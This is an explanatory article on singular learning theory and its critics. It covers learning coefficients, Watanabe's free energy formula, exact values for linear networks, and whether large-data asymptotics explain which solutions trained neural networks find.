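# Singular learning theory and its critics: do learning coefficients, basin volume or training dynamics explain which solutions neural networks find?

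## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded more than twenty years ago. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Since about 2020, a small group of mathematicians and AI safety researchers has tried to use it to explain why trained networks work on data they have not seen. Most critics accept the theorems but doubt that they explain why trained networks work on new data. Some critics emphasize how much of the parameter space good solutions occupy, and others emphasize the path that training takes.

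All sides agree that a large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, many of them useless on new data, and that training usually ends at one of the useful ones.

### A network with eight parameters

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by two weights, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z). The output adds up the two neurons, each multiplied by a readout weight:

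f(x) = a₁·max(0, u₁x₁ + v₁x₂ + b₁) + a₂·max(0, u₂x₁ + v₂x₂ + b₂)

The eight numbers on the right that are not inputs are the parameters, and each choice of values for them is a point in an eight-dimensional parameter space. Commercial networks have billions of parameters and many layers, but the same description applies.

Suppose the training data are the four rows of the "exclusive or" table, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the number that training is meant to lower, here the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent starts from random parameters. It then repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method in practice, uses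 a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the steps quick to compute but noisy.

With eight parameters and four examples, this network is overparameterised: it has more adjustable numbers than data points. It can reach zero training loss in ways that disagree elsewhere. One solution is

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), which is the distance |x₁ − x₂|.

Another is

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), a tent-shaped ridge.

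Both get all four rows exactly right, but at the point (½, ½) the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Training can produce the second function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on this task from random starting points and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions.

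Which solution is better depends on data outside the table. Suppose new inputs come evenly from the unit square and the true answer is |x₁ − x₂|. The population loss, the average loss over that distribution, is then 0 for the first solution and 1/6 for the second. If the true answer were the ridge, the two losses would swap. A solution generalises when its training loss and population loss are both low, and nobody can tell from the four rows which of the two does. In practice nobody can compute the population loss, so researchers estimate it on test examples held back from training.

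### Fitting noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and an Inception-type image network with 1,649,402 parameters, more than 27 for every image. When they trained the network on the true labels without the usual measures against overfitting, it correctly classified 100% of its training images and 85.75% of its test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again without changing the network or the optimiser's settings. The network again reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

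Memorising random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted all the labels, true and false, and test error rose steadily as the share of false labels grew. So a network can memorise many false labels and still learn the pattern in the true ones.

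Classical learning theory explains generalisation by the limited capacity of the learner. If a class of functions is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern, and theorems bound the gap between training error and error on new data for every function in the class at once. Such a bound depends on the class and the number of examples, not on the labels. It must therefore hold for the random-label run, where the gap was about 90 percentage points, which makes it too loose to be useful for the true-label run, where the gap was about 14. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For all of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per image, that is 123,072 parameters, a small fraction of what their network had.

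The classical theorems still hold. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theorems give the conditions under which a guarantee is available, and a flexible class comes without one. Successful generalisation without a guarantee doesn't contradict the theorems, but it is unexplained. The 2016 networks are tiny by present standards, and the same question arises for today's larger ones.

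### Two questions under one name

People who argue about "the generalisation puzzle" are often arguing about different questions. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, drew the clearest distinction in late 2023, when he replied to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post by Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation in neural networks. Murfet separated (i) how any overparameterised model can generalise well at all, given the traditional penalty on extra parameters, from (ii) why neural networks in particular do so in practice.

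Question (i) asks about a possibility, so a mechanism by which surplus parameters do no harm would answer it. Murfet thought that singular learning theory came close to supplying one, though several points remained open, including whether the limit of infinite data is the right idealisation. Skalse did not find (i) very mysterious, since a Bayesian can consider every computable hypothesis without difficulty.

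Question (ii) is much harder, because an answer must mention something specific to neural networks and something specific to the data. Murfet's own assessment was that the theory was far from resolving it: nobody could say what sets neural networks apart from other models with redundant parameters, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. (His fuller argument is that the theory leaves open which functions count as simple.)

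The results of Zhang and colleagues show why (ii) does not reduce to (i). They trained an Inception network and a plain fully connected network of about the same size (1,735,178 parameters) on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Both networks were overparameterised and fitted the true training labels perfectly, but Inception scored 85.75% on the test images and the fully connected network scored 52.39%. The difference must come from how well the functions each architecture tends to learn suit these images.

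Skalse illustrated the puzzle by contrasting a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which one would expect to generalise terribly, with a network of 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, which generalises well. This slightly overstates the contrast because, as a commenter pointed out, polynomial regression often shows double descent, in which test error rises as the model approaches the size just sufficient to fit the data, then falls as the model grows further. Surplus parameters can therefore be harmless, or even useful, outside neural networks too, which helps with (i) but not with (ii).

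Simplicity alone does not settle (ii) either. The classical theorems give better guarantees for smaller classes of functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data. Anyone who says that training picks simple functions still needs a reason to think that functions that are simple in that sense suit the data.

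### A Bayesian learner and a training run

Singular learning theory proves its theorems about Bayesian learners. Such a learner begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameter settings w that expresses how plausible each one is before any data arrive. Each setting also gives some probability to the data that then turn up, and this probability, taken as a function of w, is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it adds up to one. The result is the posterior:

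posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w))

Here n is the number of training examples, and Lₙ(w) is the training loss, which is the average negative log probability that the network with parameters w assigns to each example. If we assume Gaussian noise of fixed variance around the network's output, this loss is squared error, up to constants.

Summing the right-hand side over a region of parameter space and rescaling gives the region's posterior weight. The region's free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. A region can have lower free energy because it fits the data better or because it contains more prior probability, so Bayesian inference automatically takes account of the amount of room around a solution. If every parameter setting in two regions fits the data perfectly, and one region has twice the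 prior probability of the other, it also has twice the posterior weight.

It is less obvious that room matters to SGD. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the outputs of all parameter settings in proportion to their posterior weight, whereas a training run ends at a single setting. If the distance function and the ridge were the only two functions that fit the four-row table, with posterior weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the Bayesian prediction at (½, ½) would be 1/3. A training run would output either 0, from the distance function, or 1, from the ridge.

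"Learning" also means different things in the two settings, as Murfet explained in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In Bayesian learning the posterior shifts as more examples come in, while in deep learning SGD moves a single point through parameter space. One could try to connect the two by comparing the end points of many SGD runs with the posterior, but Murfet said that nobody had established such a link and that he did not expect one soon. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still lists the link as a central open question. Skalse, a critic of the theory, regards gradient descent as empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling and does not object to the theory substituting one for the other. Murfet suspects that the two differ more than Skalse thinks.

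### Many settings, one function

The parameter–function map assigns to each parameter setting the function the network computes with that setting. Many different settings produce the same function, as in the small network.

Swapping the two neurons, each with its weights and bias, leaves the sum unchanged. This holds for any activation function that all the neurons in the layer share. A layer of h neurons has h! orderings, so even a modest network has a vast number of exact copies in parameter space.

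Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its readout weight by c leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Since c can vary smoothly, the solution lies on a continuous curve of equivalent solutions. Rescaling two neurons independently gives a surface. This rescaling doesn't work for networks with the smooth activation tanh. For them, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list a sign flip, which yields more separate copies but no curve.

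If we add a third neuron that the task does not need, its two incoming weights and its bias can take any values as long as its readout weight is zero. The readout weight can likewise take any value if the incoming weights and bias are zero, but moving both groups away from zero generally makes the neuron contribute to the output. The spare neuron also joins solutions that differ by a swap of neurons 1 and 2 into one connected set, whereas rescaling alone leaves them separate. We can set the spare neuron's incoming weights and bias equal to those of neuron 1, then gradually shift neuron 1's readout weight to it, which makes neuron 1 the spare. Three such moves exchange neurons 1 and 2 without changing the function at any point.

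Textbook statistics assumes that a single parameter setting is best and that the loss rises in every direction around it, like the sides of a bowl. A model is called singular when different parameters can give the same predictions, so that the loss has no such bowl around its minima.

Other flat directions exist only because there are few data points. In the distance solution, we can replace the first neuron with max(0, (1+t)x₁ − (1+t)x₂ − t) for some positive t. The network still gets all four rows right, so the training loss remains zero, but its output changes at inputs between those rows. If the true function is |x₁ − x₂|, the population loss goes up. Murfet says explicitly that he means the geometry of the population loss.

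*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues convincingly that redundancy cannot solve the puzzle just by reducing the effective number of parameters far below the nominal number, because the network that remains can still fit random labels. Redundancy could, however, favour some solutions over others. Rescaling does little to explain such a preference, since it is available almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The spare neuron is more promising, because a function that needs only two of three neurons has free directions that a function needing all three lacks.

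There are three main explanations for why neural networks find some solutions rather than others. Singular learning theory's explanation is based on the learning coefficient, an exponent that gives the rate at which the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the error tolerance tightens. As data accumulate, the Bayesian posterior shifts towards solutions with a low learning coefficient. The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalise fill more of parameter space at ordinary tolerances, with no limit taken, and that training ends at one of them for that reason. Skalse likens training to a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data. The third explanation is that gradient descent from its usual starting points heads for particular solutions however much volume they occupy. In the linear models that Zhang and colleagues analysed, for example, SGD always converges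 to a solution with small weights.

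## The learning coefficient and what it predicts for Bayesian learning

With few examples, the posterior still gives weight to parameter settings that fit somewhat worse than the best one. As examples accumulate, the region around a solution that keeps an appreciable share of the weight shrinks. The learning coefficient describes how fast it shrinks.

### The volume law

Let L(w) be the population loss and w₀ a setting that minimises it. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is zero at the best settings and positive elsewhere. In regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, if the network can represent the true function exactly, K(w) is half the average squared difference between the network's function and the true one. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

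V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number no larger than the number of parameters d, is its multiplicity. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, read λ as a number of bits: for small ε, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting that is twice as close to the truth.

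Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Conventions differ by a factor of two because some authors define the threshold for the functions whose squares sum to K, rather than for K itself. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) uses that convention and halves the threshold to get λ.

Suppose there is a single parameter with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If K(w) = w², the loss is within the tolerance ε when |w| ≤ √ε. These values fill a fraction ε^(1/2) of the interval, so λ = 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, the fraction is ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the two fractions are 1% and 10%, and at ε = 0.00000001 they are 0.01% and 1%. The fraction is larger for the flatter loss, w⁴, and the ratio between the two grows without limit as ε shrinks.

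Multiplying K by a positive constant does not change λ. For K(w) = 100w², the fraction is ten times smaller than for w² at every small tolerance, but λ is still 1/2. So λ does not measure curvature, although people often loosely describe it as "flatness". *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a loss that rises quadratically in d′ of its d directions, K(w) = c₁w₁² + … + c_d′w_d′², and is flat in the others. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d′/2)/√(c₁⋯c_d′). The curvatures affect only the constant factor, while the number of directions that are not flat determines λ = d′/2. This is the sense in which λ is half an "effective number of parameters". For example, when K(w) = w₁² + w₂², the region within tolerance ε is a disc of area πε, and λ = 1.

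The loss w₁²w₂² fits no such count. It is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. Inside the unit square, where both parameters run from 0 to 1, we can compute the area exactly. Write s = √ε, so that the condition is w₁w₂ ≤ s. If w₁ is below s, every value of w₂ qualifies, and this strip has area s. For larger w₁, w₂ must stay below s/w₁, and integrating s/w₁ from s to 1 adds s·log(1/s). The total area is

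√ε · (1 + ½·log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the area is 0.056, compared with 0.01 for the loss w₁² on the same square. Both losses have the same exponent, and the larger area comes from the logarithm, which appears because two sets of solutions cross.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists rules for finding the coefficient without such integrals. If a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its coefficient is the sum of theirs. If it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. The sum rule gives w₁² + w₂⁴ a coefficient of 3/4, or one and a half effective parameters, so "effective parameters" should not be read as a literal count. Watanabe also states that λ = d/2 when there is a single best setting and the matrix of second derivatives there is nondegenerate.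 If that matrix is degenerate at some best setting to which the prior gives positive density, λ is strictly smaller than d/2.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a solution is the exponent we get when we count only settings in a small ball around it. The loss w₁⁴w₂² shows that the LLC can vary within one connected set of solutions. It is 1/2 on the line w₂ = 0 away from the origin, where the factor w₁⁴ is roughly constant, and 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0. The global λ is the smallest of the local values, here 1/4, because the region whose volume shrinks most slowly ends up with nearly all the volume. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, ranks solutions by lower λ and breaks ties by higher m.

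### Why every analytic loss obeys the law

The calculation for w₁²w₂² was easy because the loss is a product of powers. Most losses are not, and their sets of minima can have arbitrarily complicated cusps and crossings. To handle these, Watanabe's theory relies on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. If K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, the theorem guarantees new coordinates u in which K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)⋯. The change of coordinates scales volume by another product of powers, |u₁|^h₁·|u₂|^h₂⋯, times a positive factor.

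After that, only one-dimensional integrals remain. The set of u with u^(2k) ≤ ε, weighted by |u|^h, has volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). The smallest of these exponents is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it at one point.

To apply the method to the disc, we can substitute w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. Then w₁² + w₂² becomes u²(1 + v²), where the positive factor 1 + v² does not affect the exponent. The area element dw₁dw₂ becomes |u| du dv. With k = 1 and h = 1, the exponent is (1+1)/2 = 1, as before.

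The theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but they can be hard to find. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients, in a number of steps quadratic in the degree. Networks have far more than two parameters. Their singularities are also rarely isolated points, which *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) lists as one of the difficulties.

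### One neuron, two true functions

A network with one input and one tanh neuron, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), has two parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 1.

Suppose first that the true function is zero everywhere, so the neuron is unnecessary, like the spare one in the three-neuron network. The excess loss K is then ½a² times the average of tanh²(bx) over the inputs. As long as b stays in a bounded range, that average lies between two fixed multiples of b², so K lies between two fixed multiples of a²b². Constant factors do not affect the exponent, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as in the crossing-axes example.

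When the true function is a₀·tanh(b₀x) with a₀ and b₀ both nonzero, only (a₀, b₀) and its mirror image (−a₀, −b₀) produce it. If the inputs are varied enough, the loss around each of these points is shaped like an ordinary bowl, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

The architecture and the prior are the same in both cases, so λ depends on the model, prior and truth together and cannot be determined from the architecture alone. Murfet and colleagues looked for the same dependence on the true function in a ReLU network with five hidden neurons and 21 parameters, using true functions built from three, four and five neurons arranged around a circle. Their sampling estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. The estimates rose as predicted, but the total rise of 0.029 is about one standard deviation of the first estimate (0.027), so the tanh calculation is much stronger evidence.

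### The free energy formula

The free energy of the whole parameter space is

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) dw,

and a model with a lower free energy gives the observed data a higher probability. Watanabe's central theorem describes how it grows with the number of examples:

Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

O(1) is a random remainder that, with high probability, stays bounded as n grows. The first term measures how well the best setting fits, and the others measure how rare such settings are.

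The main terms follow from the volume law in a few lines. Ignore sampling noise for the moment and replace the training loss Lₙ with the population loss L. A factor exp(−n·L(w₀)) comes out of the integral and leaves the prior average of exp(−nK(w)). Since exp(−nK) is the integral of exp(−s) over all s above nK, we can exchange the order of integration and get

∫ φ(w)·exp(−nK(w)) dw = ∫₀^∞ exp(−s)·V(s/n) ds.

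The right-hand side averages the volume over tolerances of around 1/n. By the volume law, V(s/n) is roughly c·s^λ·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1) for large n. Integrating over s changes only the constant, so the average is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant.

The noise is the hard part of the proof. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, sketches how Watanabe handles it. Let Kₙ(w) be the excess loss on the training data. Watanabe writes

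n·Kₙ(w) = n·K(w) − √(n·K(w))·ξₙ(w),

where ξₙ carries the randomness. In the region that matters, K is around 1/n, so both terms on the right are of ordinary size and the noise affects only the bounded remainder. The trouble is that ξₙ involves dividing by √K, which is zero at exactly the best settings. In Hironaka's coordinates the division causes no difficulty, and ξₙ converges to a well-behaved Gaussian process.

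The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a simpler formula from classical statistics, is n·Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n, where ŵ is the best-fitting setting. Its derivation approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around a single minimum. For a regular model, where λ = d/2 and m = 1, BIC agrees with Watanabe's formula up to a bounded difference. For the tanh neuron with a true function of zero and 10,000 examples, BIC's complexity term is 9.2, while the corresponding terms in Watanabe's formula, λ log n − log log n, come to 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. Ignoring constants, BIC therefore understates the probability of the data under the model by a factor of roughly 900.

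With millions of parameters the discrepancy can be enormous, and BIC would reject almost any large network in favour of a small one. Murfet and colleagues call that argument against large networks a serious mathematical error, because the Gaussian approximation behind it does not apply to neural networks. They are right about the approximation, but λ can be below d/2 without being far below it, and the size of the gap has to be calculated or measured. Watanabe's replacement for BIC, in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), estimates the free energy by sampling, without requiring the value of λ.

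The formula also holds region by region, with the loss and the LLC of the best solution in each region. Wang and Murfet use this to compare two solutions A and B. The logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of A is

n·(Lₙ(B) − Lₙ(A)) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n

plus smaller terms. If the training losses are equal, the posterior comes to favour the solution with the lower LLC, but slowly: with a difference of 1/2 between the coefficients, it takes four times as much data to double the odds. A persistent difference in loss counts for much more in the long run, because it multiplies n rather than log n.

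Suppose that B's loss is higher by 0.01 per example but its LLC is lower by 6. Leaving the constants aside, B holds more posterior weight until there are about 5,100 examples, after which A takes over. Watanabe describes such jumps from one neighbourhood to another as phase transitions. (Whether the neglected constants are small enough for the formula to locate such a jump in a real dataset is a separate question.)

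### Error on new data

The generalisation error Gₙ of a Bayesian learner is the relative entropy between the truth and the learner's posterior-averaged prediction, that is, the extra log loss per new example compared with knowing the true distribution. If the model can represent the truth, Watanabe's theorem gives, on average over datasets,

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

The probability that the Bayesian learner gives to example n+1 is the probability of the first n+1 examples divided by that of the first n. The average log loss on the next example is therefore the average increase in free energy. The λ log n term contributes λ log(n+1) − λ log n to this increase, which is close to λ/n. This is only a sketch of a proof, because the bounded remainder could also change from n to n+1. If the model cannot represent the truth, the error approaches a floor above zero, and under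 the variance condition discussed below, its average distance from that floor is λ/n.

In a regular model λ is d/2, so each added parameter increases expected error by 1/(2n), even if the parameter is useless. In a singular model the increase can be smaller, or zero. Murfet had this mechanism in mind as an answer to how any overparameterised model can generalise, but its existence does not show that it is strong enough to explain generalisation in practice.

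Watanabe points out that low free energy and low error on new data are different goals. The posterior concentrates where free energy is low. In the example with solutions A and B, a learner confined to A's region has a lower expected error than one confined to B's once 6/n falls below 0.01, which happens above 600 examples. But the posterior keeps most of its weight on B until about 5,100 examples, so between 600 and 5,100 it favors the region that predicts worse.

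If the learner predicts with one setting drawn at random from the posterior instead of averaging over the posterior, its loss is called the Gibbs loss, and the expected excess over the truth is (λ+ν)/n. Here ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the settings in the posterior disagree. It is the limit, as n grows, of n/2 times the posterior variance of the log probability that a setting gives to an example. Averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm gives a lower loss than averaging the log losses, and for small disagreements the difference is half that variance, or ν/n. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) gives these definitions and the equations that link the two kinds of loss.

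A regular model that can represent the truth has ν = λ = d/2. For example, if we estimate the mean of a normal variable with variance 1, the error of the posterior mean has variance 1/n, and the error of a random draw from the posterior has variance 2/n. The excess loss of a draw is half its squared error, so it averages 1/n, while the excess loss of Bayesian prediction averages 1/(2n).

In singular models, ν and λ generally differ. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) reports that the geometrical meaning of ν is still unknown, as Watanabe had already written in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009). This is a gap in the theory's geometric picture because λ cancels out of the difference between training and test error, leaving only ν. For the Bayesian learner, that difference is 2ν/n on average.

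A training run is not designed to draw from the posterior either. Murfet and colleagues quote another of Watanabe's results, that the expected error of the best-fitting parameter setting, or of the one with the highest posterior density, is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a random process and generally exceeds λ. They tested the advantage of averaging over the posterior on simulated data from small networks with three inputs and three outputs. After training a network by gradient descent, they froze its early layers and sampled a posterior over the last one or two. They plotted the average error on new data against 1/n, so that the slope estimates the coefficient. With one hidden layer in the frozen part and a ReLU in the sampled part, the slope was 3.12 for sampling the last two layers and 5.34 for the single trained setting. With five frozen hidden layers, the slopes were 0.84 and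 1.98. Sampling did better in all four architectures they tried with full-batch training. Because the early layers stayed fixed, the experiment supports averaging rather than using a point estimate, but does not test whether the error is λ/n.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem requires the loss to be analytic. Networks with tanh satisfy this, but ReLU networks in general do not, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Murfet and colleagues give a minimal example with a single ReLU whose true bias is zero and inputs spread evenly between −N and N. Up to a constant factor, the excess loss at bias shift b is Nb² − (2/3)b³ for small positive b and Nb² − (1/3)b³ for small negative b. The two formulas have different third derivatives at zero, so no single power series describes the loss on both sides. Near b = 0 the loss still behaves like b², so the volume law holds with λ = 1/2 even though the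 loss is not analytic. Pepin Lehalleur thinks that extending the theory to such piecewise analytic losses looks possible but technically daunting. He notes that people meanwhile treat ReLU networks as close enough to analytic, which seems to work well empirically.

The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the prior density must be positive at the best solutions. A prior that is zero there changes the exponent. For example, if K(w) = w² and the prior density is proportional to |w|, λ is 1 instead of 1/2. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often recommend as an objective choice, is zero at singularities. With this prior, λ is at least d/2, so singular models lose their advantage.

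The remaining condition, relatively finite variance, matters when the model cannot represent the true distribution, as is surely the case for a network trained on photographs or text. Let f(x, w) be the extra loss of setting w over w₀ on a single example x, so that K(w) is the average of f over examples. The condition requires the average of f² to be at most a constant times K(w), so settings with nearly the same average loss as w₀ also have nearly the same loss as w₀ on individual examples. Without this condition, the noise term in the proof is no longer of size √(n·K).

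The condition fails if two different functions tie for the lowest population loss. On a given sample, one will fit better by chance, and the typical gap in total training loss grows like √n. This outgrows any multiple of log n, so for large n the posterior's preference between the two depends on chance variation in the sample rather than on their learning coefficients. Wang and Murfet's derivation of a preference for the lower LLC "among equal-loss solutions" therefore requires equal training losses. Two solutions that both fit the training data perfectly meet this requirement, but equal population loss does not guarantee it.

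### Exact values for linear networks

Linear networks are the largest family of networks with known learning coefficients. A linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no activation function in between, so it can compute only linear functions. It is still singular because many sets of matrices have the same product.

With two matrices, the output is BAx plus noise, and statisticians call the model reduced-rank regression. A model with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has eight parameters, so d/2 = 4. If the true function is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, K is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of BA.

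Near any setting where A is not zero, we can number the inputs and hidden units so that its top-left entry a₁₁ is not zero. Let b₁ and b₂ be the columns of B. The first column of BA is a₁₁b₁ + a₂₁b₂, and we can use its two entries as new parameters p₁ and p₂ in place of b₁. If we subtract a₁₂/a₁₁ times the first column from the second, what remains of the second is δ·b₂, with δ = a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁/a₁₁. One of Watanabe's rules guarantees that such a subtraction leaves λ unchanged. The loss therefore has the same λ as

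p₁² + p₂² + δ²·(b₁₂² + b₂₂²),

where b₁₂ and b₂₂ are the entries of b₂. The first two terms contribute 1/2 each. The product contributes the smaller of 1/2 (from δ) and 1 (from b₂). The sum is 3/2. Near A = 0, we can write A as a small number t times a matrix that has an entry equal to 1. This multiplies the loss by t² and the volume by |t|³, which adds a competing exponent of (3+1)/2 = 2, and 3/2 is still the minimum. So λ = 3/2, with m = 1.

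The same steps give λ = 2 when the true matrix has rank one or two, with m = 2 for rank one and m = 1 for rank two. The rank-two value agrees with a calculation by Murfet and colleagues, who find that a network with M inputs, H hidden units and H outputs has λ = HM/2 around solutions with an invertible B, compared with d/2 = H(H+M)/2.

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe published the general formula for two matrices, for all widths and ranks, in 2005. If all three layers have the same even width h and the true function is zero, the formula gives λ = 3h²/8, while d/2 is h². At width 100, λ is therefore 3,750, compared with 10,000 for d/2. If the true function has full rank, λ rises to 5,000. Redundancy thus reduces the effective number of parameters by a modest factor of between 2 and 2.7.

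Adding layers can lower λ much further below d/2. In 2024, Aoyagi extended the exact result to linear networks with any number of layers. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) restates her setting, in which the true function is itself linear and has a rank that the network can express. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that λ stays bounded in these networks as layers are added. The narrowest case, a chain of N layers with one unit each, makes this plausible. The chain computes w₁w₂⋯w_N·x, so if the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂²⋯w_N². The product rule then gives λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = N, so λ stays the same at every depth while d/2 = N/2 keeps growing.

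Exact results for nonlinear networks are scarcer. Aoyagi has obtained exact values or bounds for singularities that occur in networks with one hidden layer, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) studies bounds for the same kind of network. Cullen and colleagues derive a closed form for networks with one hidden layer whose activation squares its input. With D inputs, P outputs and H hidden neurons in general position, λ is the smaller of H(D+P−1)/2 and P·D(D+1)/4. For 14 inputs, 7 outputs and ten neurons, λ is 100, slightly below d/2 = 105. With 100 neurons, d/2 is 1,050 but λ is only 367.5. Adding more neurons does not change λ, because the network can already represent every function that a wider one could.

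*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that researchers have only sampled estimates of the learning coefficient for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and no exact values to compare them with. Researchers can check the sampling method on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives exact values, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) did.

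## Whether the large-data limit describes real datasets

The free energy formula becomes exact only as n goes to infinity. Anyone who applies it to a finite dataset drops the remainder and assumes that the terms they keep decide the comparison between solutions. The risk of error depends mostly on how close the competing solutions are in loss.

### Where the posterior switches

Suppose that a simpler solution has a learning coefficient of 10 and a loss 0.001 higher per example than its rival, which has a coefficient of 20. Leaving out constants and multiplicities, the simpler solution has more posterior weight as long as

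0.001·n < 10·log n.

At 10,000 examples the left side is 10 and the right side is 92, so the simpler solution leads by 82 nats, its largest lead at any dataset size. (One nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in posterior weight.) The lead disappears near n = 117,000, after which the rival has more weight. Within about 5,000 examples, the odds go from ten to one in favour of the simpler solution to ten to one against it. So a Bayesian learner would choose the simpler solution with a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (60,000 images) and the rival with one the size of ImageNet (about a million).

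If the neglected constants count 30 nats against the simpler solution, a factor of about 10¹³, the switch comes at about 83,000 examples instead of 117,000. Even a factor this large shifts the switch only moderately here, because the difference in total loss grows in proportion to n and soon exceeds any fixed number.

If the two losses are equal, constants matter far more. A difference of 1 in λ then contributes only log n nats, and an opposing constant of 20 nats outweighs it until n reaches e²⁰, or about 5×10⁸, which is several hundred times the size of ImageNet. The formula is therefore least dependable for comparing solutions that fit equally well, which are the ones the generalisation puzzle is about.

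### How large the constant can be

The constant depends on the prior density at the solution, on how far the flat directions extend, and on how steeply the loss rises in the others. The steepness alone can contribute a lot in a large network. If the loss is a bowl with curvatures c₁, c₂ and so on, each contributes ½·log cᵢ to the free energy. Suppose two solutions each have about 1,000 non-flat directions, and every curvature is twice as large at one of them. The doubled curvatures raise the steeper solution's free energy by about 347 nats relative to the other's. If the steeper solution's λ is lower by 10, that offsets the difference only at around 10¹⁵ examples.

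More generally, if the constant grows in proportion to the number of parameters while the difference in λ stays fixed, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Dmitry Vaintrob, who otherwise likes singular learning theory (SLT) as a model of Bayesian learning, makes this objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the formula holds for any fixed network once n is large enough. But he thinks the number of examples needed to guarantee this may be exponential in some power of the parameter count, which would make the theorem "true but boring" for realistic models.

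Vaintrob himself says this is a worst case. The difference in λ may also grow with the network. If the difference were 100 instead of 10 in the example above, about 32 data points would be enough to offset the constant. A network's size alone is not enough to tell which of these cases applies.

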